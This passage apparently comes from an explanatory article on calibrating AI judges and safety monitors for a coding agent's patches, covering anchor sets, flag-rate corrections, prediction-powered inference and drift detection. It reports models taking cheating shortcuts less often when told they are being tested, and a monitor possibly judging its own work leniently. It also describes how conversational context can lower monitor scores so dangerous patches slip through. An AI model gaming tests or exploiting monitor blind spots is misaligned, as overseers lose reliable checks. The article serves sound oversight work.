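All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and even within the Sonnet family they went in both directions. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected silent changes, in which only severity moved. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes to its software may have contributed.

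Halo occurs when one overall impression spreads into scores that should be separate. Sunkavalli's audit didn't establish that AI judges show more of it than people do. The planned comparison put the judges slightly above trained raters, but the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people had marked English ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the judges showed less halo on both sets of essays. On one set, the correlation between traits that remained after fitting the Rasch model had a median of 0.19 for the judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other set, the figures were 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question open.

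The judges had to answer with scores alone, in at most 100 tokens, so judges that reason in writing first might behave differently.

### How far anchor essays help

The simplest correction for severity uses an anchor set, a fixed group of cases with trusted human scores. The judge scores the anchors, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on them from all its later scores. Sunkavalli tested this after the main study. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points without correction to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

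Basic statistics explains why the gains level off. Suppose a judge's errors vary by 160 points around their average. An estimate of that average from n essays has a standard error of 160/√n, so the typical error after correction is

√(160² + 160²/n)

This gives 168, 163 and 161 points for 10, 30 and 100 essays, close to what Sunkavalli measured. More anchors improve the estimate of the offset, but they can't remove the 160 points of disagreement about individual essays.

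The remaining disagreement matters when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Correction therefore reduced wrong decisions from more than half of the essays to about a quarter. These error rates are measured against a single human score for each essay, and those scores contain errors too.

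A single offset may not suit both good and bad work. On two of the four English sets, the judges' scores were compressed, with weak essays scored relatively high and strong ones relatively low. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A company that corrects its monitor by the average error might therefore overcorrect the safe patches and undercorrect the dangerous ones. To find out, it would have to check the error on its anchors at each level of risk.

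A small anchor set is also enough to detect most version changes. Sunkavalli simulated a check that scores the same 20 essays with the old and new versions and compares the results. It detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points for Opus, took about 100 essays. The company can choose how many essays to use by deciding how small a shift would affect its decisions.

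To reduce halo, Sunkavalli tried scoring each criterion in a separate call. Among six cheaper judges, this roughly halved the median unexplained correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. There is some evidence that separate calls also improve accuracy, which lower correlations alone don't guarantee. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rated 65 transcripts on whether AI agents had mentioned being tested. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.815 when it rated only that quality and at 0.763 when it rated forty qualities at once. However, the human rater had read the judges' scores and reasons first. An engineer who labels anchors should not see the monitor's score, because the label may then repeat the error it is supposed to reveal.

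### Correcting a flag rate

A developer may care less about individual scores than about a total, such as the share of an agent's patches that are dangerous. The share that the monitor flags is a poor estimate, because the monitor misses some dangerous patches and flags some safe ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous patches that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe patches that it leaves alone. If t is the true share of dangerous patches, then

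share flagged = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

t = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose engineers label a set of patches and find that the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it then flags 8% of new patches, the estimated share of dangerous patches is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 10,000 patches, that would be about 353 dangerous ones. The monitor would flag about 318 of these, along with 482 safe ones.

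*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) extends this correction to AI judges and derives its margin of error. With 100 labelled patches of each kind, the company's estimate of 3.5% would have a margin of about 5 percentage points, which makes it almost useless. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, because a small error in the estimated false alarm rate, multiplied by thousands of safe patches, can exceed the total number of dangerous ones. With 1,000 labelled safe patches, the margin falls to about 1.7 points. Under the paper's rule for dividing up the labels, the company would label about eight safe patches for every dangerous one.

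Calibration is not always the best use of human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With the same number of human votes, a plain average of the votes would have been more precise than any of the calibrated judges. Calibration is worth doing when the judge is accurate enough, as GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The share of dangerous patches can change freely, which is useful because a labelled set often contains more dangerous patches than normal work does. But contamination changes the judge itself. Suppose the engineers labelled isolated patches, while in daily use the monitor reads each patch after a long, friendly conversation that lowers its risk scores. Its sensitivity falls to 0.60 and its specificity rises to 0.97.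 The true share is still 3.5%, but the monitor now flags only

0.60 × 0.035 + 0.03 × 0.965 ≈ 0.05

or 5% of the patches. The old correction turns this into (0.05 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, which is zero. The company would conclude that its agent had stopped writing dangerous patches, just as the number getting past the monitor rose from about 35 to 141 in every 10,000.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it assesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to both models, Gemma came out 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and the margins of error excluded the true difference.

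The correction did more harm than good because the judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Gemma's mistakes may have been harder to spot, so contamination isn't necessarily the cause. Either way, a company that changes its coding agent can't assume the monitor's old error rates still apply.

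### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the judge's average over all the cases and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a small labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on all cases + average of (human − judge) on the labelled cases

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Suppose engineers label 1,000 randomly chosen patches from the friendly conversations described above. They find that 35 are dangerous, while the monitor flagged 50, so the average difference is −1.5 percentage points. The monitor flags 5% of all patches, so the estimate is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5%, which is correct. The engineers didn't need to know the monitor's new sensitivity or even that a friendly conversation had affected it.

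The labelled patches must come from the same conditions as the rest. On the original isolated patches, the monitor flagged 8% when 3.5% were dangerous, a difference of −4.5 points. Applying that difference to the new flag rate of 5% gives 5 − 4.5 = 0.5%, which is almost as wrong as the other correction. Lee and colleagues also show that this method, unlike Rogan and Gladen's, gives wrong estimates when the labelled set has a different share of dangerous cases than the rest.

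The basic form can even be worse than ignoring the monitor. At the original error rates, most of its flags are false alarms, and the human–judge difference varies about 46% more from patch to patch than the engineers' labels do. A refined version, PPI++, solves this by giving the judge a weight:

estimate = human average on the labelled cases + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the labelled cases)

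With λ = 0, PPI++ uses only the human labels. The best λ for this monitor is about 0.39, which makes 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,500 alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan and Gladen's correction when the assumptions of both hold. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, so it didn't fully correct for such poor judges.

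Random sampling is easy to get wrong in practice. The company's engineers already review every blocked patch, but these labels don't cover the dangerous patches that the monitor let through. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on evaluating AI this way assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label. There are versions for other sampling schemes, but they have to account for how each case was chosen.

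*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly routine for collecting fresh labels, in which at least three people rate about 300 recent explanations from a recommendation system, including some that the judge rejected. The developers then check whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. They deliberately favour newer items in the sample, because problems are most likely there, so they would need to reweight it to estimate an overall rate.

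### A shift that depends on context

Correcting a judge's average error can leave most of the contamination in individual verdicts. Suppose an angry message lowers a monitor's risk score by one point and appears in 10% of conversations. On a random sample, the monitor's average error is −0.1, so the company adds 0.1 to every score. The average error is now zero, but scores for conversations with angry messages are still 0.9 points too low, and all the others are 0.1 too high.

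An anchor set scored in a neutral context would not reveal the problem. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label a fixed set of 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, and changed only a sentence in the judges' instructions about the consequences of their verdicts. A judge based on DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of the borderline harmful answers from one benchmark as unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the assessed model being deployed to millions of users.

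That was the largest drop in the experiment, and the judge's verdicts varied somewhat at random. But the other two judges, which ran without random sampling, also flagged 4 to 7 percentage points fewer of these answers under every version of the extra sentence. A keyword search of the first judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences. A developer who calibrated any of these judges with the neutral instructions would have overestimated how much harmful material it catches.

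*Who Drifted*, by Li (2026), shows the uses and limits of fixed anchors. When a product's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. Li mixed human-labelled anchors into a stream of live cases and had the current judge rescore the anchors repeatedly. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

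With 200 anchors, and one rescored for every five live cases, Li's method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It typically needed about 500 live cases, because the new version was only slightly more lenient. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 live cases, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, this smaller set-up wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

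The company also has to be careful about checking repeatedly, because a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate has a new chance to raise a false alarm each time someone runs it. When Li ran one after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, and it raises an alarm if the winnings reach 20 times the starting stake. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching that level is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. The method raised false alarms in 3% of streams.

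But Li's anchors go to the judge in separate calls, so neither an angry message in a live conversation nor a fault in the product can affect their scores. This isolation makes the anchors useful for identifying a new judge version, but it also means they can't be used to detect contamination.

### Anchors inside real contexts

The company could instead place its anchors in copies of real conversations. It would replace the agent's latest patch with one that has a trusted label, and have the monitor score that patch with everything it normally reads, including the earlier messages. The monitor would then score the same patch in a fresh call, and the company would compare the two scores. With 50 anchors and 20 randomly chosen conversations, this would take 1,000 scores in context and 50 without, plus repeats to measure noise, but no new human labels. The company could also see how much the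 difference between the two scores varies across conversations.

The patch has to fit the conversation. If the messages discuss a website and the anchor changes a payment system, the monitor's suspicion may be justified. The anchors should also include patches by the agent that the company uses, since a monitor can judge its own work more leniently. The results apply only to the input that the company tested, so if it later adds old verdicts to the monitor's prompt, it will have to repeat the test. Guerra and colleagues point out that clinical trials specify in advance what the person assessing a patient may know, while evaluations with AI judges often don't report what the judge saw.

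The monitor might also recognise an anchor as a test and judge it more carefully. The evidence on this comes from AI agents doing tasks, and it may not carry over to judges. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its performance if the description was correct and worsened it if the description was wrong.

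*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found a larger effect from adding a single sentence to the prompt. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

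If judges behave similarly, a monitor might treat a familiar or oddly tidy patch differently from the agent's everyday work. The company can avoid this by choosing cases after the monitor has judged them. Engineers would label a random sample of last week's patches without seeing the monitor's scores. The monitor couldn't have singled out the sampled patches, and it scored each one in its real context.

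Dangerous patches are rare, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 35. If the monitor caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 0.60 from the original 0.90, but not from 0.70. Anchors placed in real conversations can include as many dangerous patches as the company has labelled, so they can measure sensitivity more precisely. If the monitor catches a much larger share of dangerous patches among the anchors than in the random sample, the anchors are either easier to judge or recognisable as tests.
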